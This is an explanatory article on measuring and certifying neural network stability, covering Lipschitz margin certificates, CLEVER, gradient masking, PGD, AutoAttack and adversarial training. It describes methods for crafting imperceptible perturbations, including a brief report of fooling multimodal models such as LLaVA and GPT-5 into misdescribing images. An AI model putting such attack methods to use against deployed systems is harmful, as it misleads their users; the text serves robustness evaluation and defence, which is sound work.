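# Sensitivity analysis of neural networks and the certification of input-output stability

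## What input-output stability means and how it is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much the output can change when the input changes a little. A network has *input-output stability* when a limited change in its input causes only a limited change in its output. This property matters wherever a network processes data from a camera, microphone or medical scanner, because every sensor adds noise and some people will alter inputs on purpose.

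Training a network to give accurate answers does not make it stable. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's label. They found such a change for every image and every network they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. For the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The direction of the change matters more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right, while deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

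The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured it on LLaVA, an open model that describes images. Changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 lowered the model's CIDEr score, which measures agreement between its captions and human ones, from 121.30 to 12.86 on a standard set of photographs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used visually subtle changes to make the commercial models GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a different scene in up to 97% of attempts.

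*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with random weights. It proves that, with high probability, some change to the input of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the network's answer, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the count of numbers in it. For an input of a million numbers, that is roughly a thousandth of the input's length, up to a constant factor that depends on the architecture. A single step along the gradient is enough to find the change. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much, and it applies to networks before training. Still, it suggests that faulty training data cannot be the whole explanation for this sensitivity.

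### A network as a chain of simple steps

The standard network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies an *activation function* ρ to every entry of the result, so that z becomes ρ(Wz + b). A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without activation functions, the chain would reduce to a single matrix multiplication, and its sensitivity would be easy to compute.

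A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the highest score minus the second-highest. With scores of 5, 2 and 1, the network predicts the first class with a margin of 3. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities, but this doesn't change their order, so an analysis of the prediction can use the scores directly.

### Measuring a change and its amplification

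Measuring the size of a change requires a *norm*, a rule that gives every vector a length. The p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute entries and takes the p-th root, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute entry. The vector (3, −4) has a 1-norm of 7, a 2-norm (the ordinary Euclidean length) of 5 and an ∞-norm of 4. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes how the smallest harmful changes to an image differ between norms. Under the 1-norm they concentrate on a few pixels, in the extreme case on one. Under the 2-norm they spread out but stay localised, and under the ∞-norm they affect every pixel slightly.

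The *perturbation ball* of radius R around an input x contains every input within distance R of it:

B_p(x, R) = { y : ‖y − x‖_p ≤ R }

A radius means little unless its norm is also given. Around the point (0.5, 0.5), with R = 0.1, the ∞-norm ball contains (0.6, 0.6), but the Euclidean ball does not, because that point is 0.141 away. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an ∞-norm ball of radius 4/255 around it includes points at a Euclidean distance of up to about 6.1.

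The *Jacobian* at a point is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For the function F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², x₁ + x₂) at the point (2, 0), its rows are (4, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in input gives approximately the change in output. If x₁ rises by 0.01, the first output should rise by about 0.04, and it actually rises by 0.0401. The approximation may get worse farther from the point.

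The *spectral norm* of a matrix measures how strongly it can amplify a change. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and it equals the largest singular value. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) turns (1, 0) into (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and turns (0, 1) into zero. Its spectral norm is 5, although no entry exceeds 4.

The *Lipschitz constant* extends this idea from matrices to whole functions. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs u and v (strictly, the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds):

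L = max ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit on the Lipschitz constant, describes this constant as the "worst-case gain". A *global* constant covers all inputs, and a *local* one covers a region. The function x² has a local constant of 2 between −1 and 1 and of 20 between −10 and 10, but it has no finite global constant.

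The Lipschitz constants of a network's individual parts are simple. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states that the constant of a matrix layer is the spectral norm of its matrix, regardless of the added vector b, and that the constant of ReLU is 1. The review also states that for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the greatest length of the gradient in that region. Evaluating the gradient at one point therefore gives a lower bound on the constant, but a guarantee needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

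### The margin certificate

A *certificate* is a computed proof that a property, here an unchanged prediction, holds for every input in a perturbation ball. The *certified radius* is the radius of that ball. The simplest certificate follows from the Lipschitz constant.

Take a classifier with a single score F that answers "yes" when F is positive and "no" when it is negative. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, or any larger number. For every change δ of the input,

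|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖.

The sign can flip only if the score moves by at least |F(x)|. An input change δ moves the score by at most L‖δ‖, so the prediction holds for every change shorter than the certified radius, |F(x)| / L. With a score of 3 and a constant of 6, this radius is 0.5.

With several classes the winner can lose in two ways at once, by falling and by having a rival rise. Write a for the vector of score changes, so that ‖a‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ in the Euclidean norm. The lead of the winner c over a rival j changes by a_c − a_j, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

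|a_c − a_j| ≤ √2 · √(a_c² + a_j²) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖.

The lead over every rival is at least the margin. It stays positive as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ is below the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For the scores 5, 2 and 1 and a constant of 2, the radius is 3 / 2.83, or about 1.06. In the worst case, the top score falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5, so they meet at 3.5. This change in the scores has length 2.12, and with a constant of 2 it requires an input change of at least 1.06. Luo and colleagues extend the result to any p-norm, provided the same norm is used for input and output. The factor √2 then becomes 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for the 1-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm.

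Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant is very informative alone. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both ten times larger but leaves the radius unchanged, so a wide margin is evidence of stability only if the Lipschitz constant has also been bounded.

The formula can also certify a much smaller radius than the true one. Consider two scores, x and x − 1. Their difference is always 1, so no change of input can reverse their order. But the pair has a Lipschitz constant of √2 and a margin of 1, so the formula certifies a radius of only 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko get a tighter result by bounding how fast the difference between two scores can change. They divide the top score's lead over each other score by the largest gradient norm of that difference within a ball of radius R around the input, and take the smallest result. The guarantee cannot extend beyond R, because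 the gradient bound holds only inside the ball, so they choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. For linear classifiers, this radius is exact.

A bound computed inside a ball can also certify a much larger radius than a global one. Hein and Andriushchenko explain this with an ideal classifier, which is nearly flat across each class and changes sharply between classes. Suppose a score equals −1 up to x = 0, rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, and stays there. The rise gives it a global constant of 200, which certifies a radius of only 0.005 at x = −1, although the sign doesn't change until 1.005 away. A local bound over a ball that excludes the rise certifies nearly all of that distance.

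How much these losses matter in practice is an empirical question, and Tsuzuku and colleagues measured them on a small image classifier. Constant factors aside, four quantities stand in a fixed order:

margin / computed bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest change that alters the prediction

On a network with ordinary training, the steps from left to right were factors of about 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. These factors are approximate because the researchers estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find and the last quantity from an attack. Most of the loss came from computing an upper bound on the global constant, and comparatively little came from using a global constant instead of a local one. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack needed a median change of 0.97. When the researchers trained the network to enlarge its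 certified radii, the factors shrank to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

A tiny certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a small input change can do harm. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a large bound on the Lipschitz constant does not show that harmful small changes exist, although a small bound rules them out.

### Other uses of the same words

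"Sensitivity analysis" has at least three meanings, which give different results even for a function as simple as 3x₁ + x₂. One is dividing the variance of the output among the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, x₁ accounts for 90% of the output variance and x₂ for 10%. Another is taking the derivatives at a point, which are 3 and 1. The third is finding the largest possible change in output per unit of Euclidean change in the input, which is √10, or about 3.16, and occurs when x₁ and x₂ change in the ratio 3 to 1.

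These answers are consistent for a linear function but may not be for a network. The score ReLU(x − 1) has a derivative of 0 at x = 0, but increasing the input from there by 3 raises it to 2. A narrow spike in a rarely visited region adds almost nothing to the variance of the output but can still ruin a worst-case guarantee. Only a worst-case bound can support a certificate. The thesis *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) uses "sensitivity analysis" more broadly, for a network's response to changes in its inputs and its own parameters, and uses Lipschitz limits to restrain the response to inputs.

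"Input-output stability" also has a meaning in control engineering, where it applies to systems that run over time, such as an autopilot. It requires a bounded gain, meaning that the size of the whole output signal must not exceed a fixed multiple of the size of the whole input signal. This is a stronger requirement than a bound on one evaluation of a network. For example, a system that doubles its previous output at every step and adds the new input has a modest Lipschitz constant at each step, but a disturbance of 0.001 grows to more than 1 after ten steps and keeps growing. When a network is part of a feedback loop, stability therefore depends on the gain over time, not just on a single evaluation.

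### Robust, certifiable, sound and complete

A network is *robust* at an input if no change within the stated ball alters its prediction. It is *certifiable* if a computation can determine whether this is true. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool, but there may be no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a short formula gives the input's distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. For example, a classifier with score 100x − 1 has an exact certified radius of 0.01 at x = 0.

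The true safe radius is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. It is usually impractical to compute exactly, so tools bound it from above and below. An *attack* is an algorithm that searches a perturbation ball for an input that changes the prediction. If it finds one, the true radius can be no larger than the distance to that input. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that the prediction stays the same within a given distance. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.9 and a certificate covers 0.2, the true radius is between 0.2 and 0.9.

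Certifiers and verifiers differ in what one asks of them. A certifier takes a network and an input and returns a radius. A *verifier* takes a radius as well, and returns a proof that the prediction holds throughout that ball, a counterexample, or the answer "unknown". Two words describe how far to trust such a tool:

- A certifier is *sound* if it never certifies a property that is false. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that always returned "unknown" would have it.
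- A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. By calling it again and again and halving the interval of possible radii each time, one could narrow down the true radius as far as one liked.

The margin certificate is sound as long as L is an upper bound. It does not produce counterexamples, and it can fail to certify a robust input, as in the example with scores x and x − 1.

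Researchers compare whole networks by their results on a set of test inputs. *Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers a stated radius. Correctness is required because a certificate can also cover an input that the network misclassifies. *Attacked accuracy* is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Robust accuracy, the share that is both correct and truly robust, lies between the two. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack breaks 30 of those, and a certifier proves 45 of the remaining 60 safe. Certified accuracy is then 45%, attacked accuracy is 60%, and whether the network is robust on the other 15 images is unknown.

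Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst-case perturbation, and a stronger attack can lower it substantially. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with FARE, an image encoder trained to resist attacks. With perturbations limited to an ∞-norm of 8/255, the same network's average accuracy on questions about images was 25.92% under one attack and 14.19% under a more thorough one.

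The radius within which a network is proven stable can be much smaller than the radius at which known attacks succeed. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers and certified a Euclidean radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 86.90% at a radius of 0.2, 55.11% at 0.5 and 17.69% at 1.0. The radius at which its robust accuracy fell to one half therefore lay between 0.029 and 1.0, a more than thirtyfold range. Much of the work since then has gone into narrowing such gaps.

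### The worked network

One network is small enough to check by hand and still contains the difficulties of large ones. It has a single input x and the score

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.

The first layer multiplies x by 1 and by −1 and applies ReLU to both results. The second layer adds the two numbers and subtracts 1. The hidden values are 0.4 and 0 at x = 0.4, and 0 and 0.4 at x = −0.4, so the score is −0.6 in both cases. In general, the score is F(x) = |x| − 1. The network outputs "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative.

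At x = 0, the score is −1 and the answer is "no". The score rises to zero at x = 1 and x = −1, and the answer is "yes" beyond those points. The true safe radius around x = 0 is therefore 1. This radius is the same under every p-norm because there is only one input variable.

The slope of |x| − 1 never exceeds 1 in either direction, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the margin certificate at x = 0 gives a radius of |−1| / 1 = 1, which is exact. A program has to work out the sensitivity from the network's weights. The two ReLU branches are never positive at the same time, and a method that overlooks this will overstate the sensitivity and certify a radius below 1. A method that tries only some of the inputs near 0 may miss the points where the answer changes and suggest a radius above 1.

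## Estimates of sensitivity from derivatives and samples

Several standard tools measure how steeply a network's output changes, or which inputs matter most, by computing derivatives at chosen points or running the network on many sampled inputs. They work on networks far too large for most proofs, but none proves a limit on the output change, because they leave most of the perturbation ball unexamined.

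### Small errors in the weights

Early sensitivity analysis was concerned with imprecise machines. Yeung, Cloete and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks*, trace the field to the 1960s, when the engineer Bernard Widrow studied how likely a network was to misclassify its input if its weights contained errors. Hardware designers later needed to know how precisely to store each weight. They used a Taylor expansion around the trained weights, which approximates the effect of small weight errors Δw₁, Δw₂ and so on as

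ΔF ≈ (∂F/∂w₁)Δw₁ + (∂F/∂w₂)Δw₂ + …

Rounding every weight to a multiple of q causes errors with a variance of about q²/12. If these errors are independent, the variance of the output error is about q²/12 times the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A designer can choose the largest q that keeps this error tolerable.

The approximation may fail for larger errors. In the worked network at x = 0.4, the derivative of the score with respect to the first weight is 0.4. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.04, as predicted. Reducing it to −0.5 would, by the approximation, lower the score by 0.6, but it lowers it by only 0.4 because ReLU's output cannot go below zero.

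### Jacobian norms and gradient maps

The same expansion works for changes in the input, with derivatives from the Jacobian. Software computes them by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule layer by layer. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input. For an image classifier, a *gradient map* displays these derivatives as a picture, highlighting the pixels that most influence a class score.

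A map can also show how a change at one input pixel spreads through the output. *Poppy* (2026) computes such maps for networks that estimate surface orientation from a single photograph. For each output pixel, it takes the nine derivatives of the predicted direction's three components with respect to the chosen input pixel's three colour values, and combines them into a *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares.

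The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J measures average sensitivity, while the spectral norm measures the worst case. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) derives this by adding a little independent noise of variance ε to every input. The expected squared change in the output is then approximately ε‖J‖_F². For a network with one output and d inputs, a random change therefore typically moves the score only 1/√d as far as the most harmful change of the same length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. This helps explain why the digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested withstood random noise much better than deliberate changes.

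Whichever norm is used, a Jacobian describes the network only very near one point. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) note in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* that gradients often vanish when the score is near its maximum. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a score z into a probability, has a slope of only 0.000045 at z = 10, yet reducing z to 0 lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0.5. The Integrated Gradients method reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one, but it examines only that line.

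In the worked network, the gradient at x = 0 is misleading. ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so software has to assign a value. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX use 0, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) report in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. Both ReLU units receive an input of exactly 0, so the computed gradient is 0·1 + 0·(−1) = 0. This suggests perfect stability, although the slope has size 1 everywhere else and the answer changes at a distance of 1. Any other value s would also give a gradient of s·1 + s·(−1) = 0.

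Computed derivatives can also overestimate sensitivity. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They prove that the chain rule gives valid results for almost all ReLU networks, provided the software may use any slope between 0 and 1 at each kink.

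In exact arithmetic, a unit would rarely receive an input of exactly 0, but rounding makes this more common. Bertoin and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks and computed their weight gradients on images of handwritten digits, first with a ReLU slope of 0 at 0 and then with a slope of 1. The choice changed the gradients for all of the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% in 32-bit and none in 64-bit.

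### Variance-based indices

Sobol indices avoid the dependence on a single point by letting the inputs vary over a whole range. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs, which must be independent. Each input has a first-order index S and a total index T:

S_i = Var(E[F | x_i]) / Var(F)

T_i = E[Var(F | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(F)

To find S_i, one holds x_i fixed, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies with x_i. To find T_i, one holds the other inputs fixed, measures the variance that x_i alone causes, and averages the result over all settings of those inputs. The total index T_i includes interactions, so it is never smaller than the first-order index S_i.

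The function F = x₁ + x₂x₃, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, has an output variance of 2. The input x₁ has S = T = 0.5. Both x₂ and x₃ have S = 0 because neither has any effect on average. They have T = 0.5 because each determines the sign of the other's contribution. A designer who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly discard x₂ and x₃.

Fel and colleagues apply the method to image classifiers. They divide an image into regions, fade each region by a random amount towards a baseline such as black, and record the resulting scores. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works when the weights are unavailable. In one picture of a lynx, the ear tips were important to the classifier only if an eye was also visible. Covering one region at a time can miss such interactions. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*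 (2025) notes that the analysed quantity can also be the model's error instead of a score.

Sobol indices do not measure how steep a network is. Multiplying every output of a network by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times larger but leaves the indices unchanged. A narrow spike can also be very steep and barely change them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the output is x₁ plus a triangular spike in x₂ of height 1 and width 0.0002. The index of x₂ is about 0.08%, although on the spike the output changes 10,000 times as fast with x₂ as with x₁.

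### The largest gradient in a sample

A more direct way to look for the worst case is to compute the gradient at many random points and keep the largest norm. Apart from errors at kinks, this gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) samples 50,000 points to check methods that compute upper bounds. A supposed upper bound that is below the sampled maximum must be wrong.

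If the input change is measured in the p-norm, the gradient must be measured in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An input change measured in the ∞-norm requires the 1-norm of the gradient, because the most harmful change moves every input by the full permitted amount, up or down according to the sign of the derivative with respect to that input.

Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constants of small networks to measure how much such estimates fall below them. The sampled maximum was 42% too low on average for networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and 33% too low for networks trained on artificial data. In the margin certificate, a constant that is 42% too low makes the radius 72% too large.

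### CLEVER

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, tries to correct this shortfall statistically. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates the radius that Hein and Andriushchenko's local formula would give. For an input x₀ and a rival class j, the steps are:

1. Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class j, so that g(x₀) is the current lead.
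2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around x₀, compute the norm of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and take its upper endpoint â as the estimated Lipschitz constant.
5. Return the smaller of g(x₀)/â and R.

The input's score is the smallest result over all rival classes. For example, if the lead is 3 and the batch maxima lie between 4.1 and 4.8, the fitted endpoint might be 5, which gives a score of 0.6.

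The fit relies on extreme value theory. As batches grow, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maxima can converge to only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper endpoint, as the gradient norms of a Lipschitz function must. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

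where a is the endpoint and b and c control the scale and shape. For nearly all the images they examined, a statistical test found no significant conflict between the fitted curve and the sampled maxima. Such a test can't detect a steep region that no sample has reached.

CLEVER gives the right answer on the worked network. Almost every sampled point has a slope of size 1, so the estimated constant is 1, and the score is also 1 if R is at least 1.

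On real networks, the score is sometimes larger than the distance at which an attack succeeds. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful change. They ran it on 100 photographs to try to make each network choose the class to which it had assigned the lowest probability. The attack succeeded at a Euclidean distance smaller than the score on 4% of the images for the classifiers ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and on 25% for Inception-v3. The researchers describe the differences on Inception-v3 as fairly small. But for a network with one hidden layer, trained on small colour images, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, while the attack's average change was 0.262.

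The estimated constant can be too low or too high, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true constant. In the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on the digit networks and 28% too high on the artificial data.

### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His argument concerns *gradient masking*, which makes a network's gradients uninformative and causes many attacks to fail. He places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each input up to a multiple of 1/255. The predictions hardly change, but the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so almost every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant. With this staircase added to the network in the worked example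 and R = 5, CLEVER returns a score of 5, although the answer still changes at a distance of about 1.

CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase does not have, so Goodfellow also gives a version with steep ramps instead of jumps. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling one as small as desired. With a single input and ramps that cover a billionth of its range, CLEVER's 512,000 samples together have about a 0.05% chance of hitting a ramp. Masking can also happen by accident, without any warning from CLEVER, for instance when a sigmoid unit becomes so flat that the computer rounds its slope to zero.

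Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that their method is for designers who know how their network processes its input. They compute gradients from the raw scores to avoid the flat parts of the final probability function. They expect random sampling to escape small flat regions. If the network contains an operation such as a staircase function, they treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. On the worked network, this restores the correct score of 1.

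They tested the remedy on DenseNet, an image classifier with 121 layers, and the masking steps no longer inflated the score. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 after they added a step that reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 when they used JPEG compression instead.

The remedy works when the designer knows about the masking step. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case, but he was concerned about masking that nobody notices. Even with correct gradients, the samples can miss a narrow steep region. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as scalable and often accurate but say it provides no formal certificates.

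The reply also introduces a second-order version for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the length b of the gradient of g at x₀ and an estimate a of the largest spectral norm of g's matrix of second derivatives in the ball. The estimated radius is the value of r at which g(x₀) − br − ar²/2 reaches zero, or R if R is smaller. On a seven-layer network, the second-order version raised the average score against the runner-up class from 0.024 to 0.026 but lowered it against the least likely class from 0.057 to 0.051. The result is still an estimate because a comes from samples.

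### Uses in design

These tools are most useful for choices that a designer can check afterwards, such as which network to use. Novak and colleagues examined thousands of fully connected image classifiers and found that those with smaller average Jacobian norms tended to perform better on new images. Training on random labels raised the norm, and training on shifted copies of the images lowered it. They warn that the connection may not hold for tasks such as weather forecasting. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that sensitivity predicts a network's test error even before training, so designers can use it to compare architectures without training each one.

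Sensitivity measures also help select input features, one of the main applications that Yeung and colleagues describe. If the total Sobol index of an input is close to zero, the designer can remove the input, retrain the network and check whether accuracy drops. Guaranteeing that the input never matters would require a bound over its whole range.

Weng and colleagues suggest that if an attack needs a much larger change than the CLEVER score, a stronger attack may exist. A sampled gradient can also show in advance that a Lipschitz bound cannot certify the required radius. Suppose the lead over a rival class is 3, the required radius is 0.5, and a correctly computed gradient of that lead somewhere in the ball has a norm of 10. A Lipschitz bound over the ball must then be at least 10, so it can certify a radius of at most 0.3, and only another kind of proof could succeed. Sampling took about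 a third of a second on the digit networks of Jordan and Dimakis, which had 60 hidden units, while computing the exact Lipschitz constant took 69 seconds on average.

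## Adversarial testing and what it can show

An attack is much better than random sampling at finding rare failures because it uses the result of each test to select the next input.

### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train them. It works as follows:

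1. Choose a *loss*, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
2. Start at a random point in the ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under the ∞-norm, this means moving every entry by α, up or down according to the sign of its derivative.
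4. If the new point is outside the ball, *project* it, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside. Under the ∞-norm, this limits each entry to within R of its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times. If the prediction has not changed, restart from another random point.

For the ∞-norm, one step is

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old))),

where L is the loss and Π is the projection. Take two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.20, a radius of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04, and suppose that the loss rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. Starting from the original image, the attack moves to (0.54, 0.16), then to (0.58, 0.12), and then to (0.62, 0.08), which the projection changes to (0.60, 0.10).

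More steps and restarts make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that they had trained to resist attacks, using attacks within an ∞-norm radius of 0.3. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% under a single gradient step to 93.2% under 40 smaller steps and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

The worked network shows why the starting point matters. At x = 0 the correct answer is "no", so the loss rises with the score, |x| − 1. Software computes a gradient of 0 there, and the sign of 0 is 0, so an attack that starts exactly at x = 0 never moves and finds no failure at any radius or number of steps. From any other starting point, the attack follows the slope away from zero. With a radius of 1.5, a start at 0.2 ends at 1.5 and a start at −0.2 ends at −1.5. The score at both endpoints is 0.5, which changes the answer to "yes". With a radius below 1, the attack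 finds no failure because none exists.

On real networks the loss has many separate peaks within the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks, although they accepted that isolated higher ones could exist.

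### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail because of its settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes.

The gradient of the loss shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability p to the correct class. With two classes, it is proportional to 1 − p. If the correct class's score leads by 110, then 1 − p is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the attack stops changing the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can therefore defeat the attack without changing any prediction. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses these rounding errors and proposes rescaling the scores before computing the loss, so that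 the gap between the top two has a fixed size chosen to keep the error small.

Croce and Hein's own solution was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- The first is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It begins with large steps. When progress slows, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.
- Another version of PGD uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss is the correct class's lead over its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with a minus sign in front. For the scores 5, 2 and 1 it is −3/4, and for 50, 20 and 10 it is still −3/4. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at up to nine rival classes in turn.
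- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores, so uninformative gradients do not affect it.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

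The individual results show why one attack is not enough. One network had an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the scale-free one. On another, FAB left the accuracy at its original 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Even on the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, random search was slightly more effective than gradients, reducing accuracy to 88.56% rather than 90.57%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

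### Adversarial training

The defence that researchers most often test in this way is *adversarial training*, which uses attacked inputs as training examples. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a problem with two levels:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of [ the largest loss within the perturbation ball ]

In each round of training, PGD searches for a damaging change to each example, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. This made a large difference to the digit network. With ordinary training, a single gradient step had cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

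Accuracy falls further under attack when the images are harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images but only 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD with a radius of 8/255.

Training against PGD attacks gives no guarantee, because PGD only approximates the largest loss. As Brau and colleagues point out, the training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the true worst case may be higher. The gap between the two can be very wide if the training attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with single-step attacks at a large radius, the networks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to PGD.

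### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

By 2018, resistance to PGD and similar attacks had become standard evidence for a new defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. None came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, the problem that Goodfellow had raised about CLEVER. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

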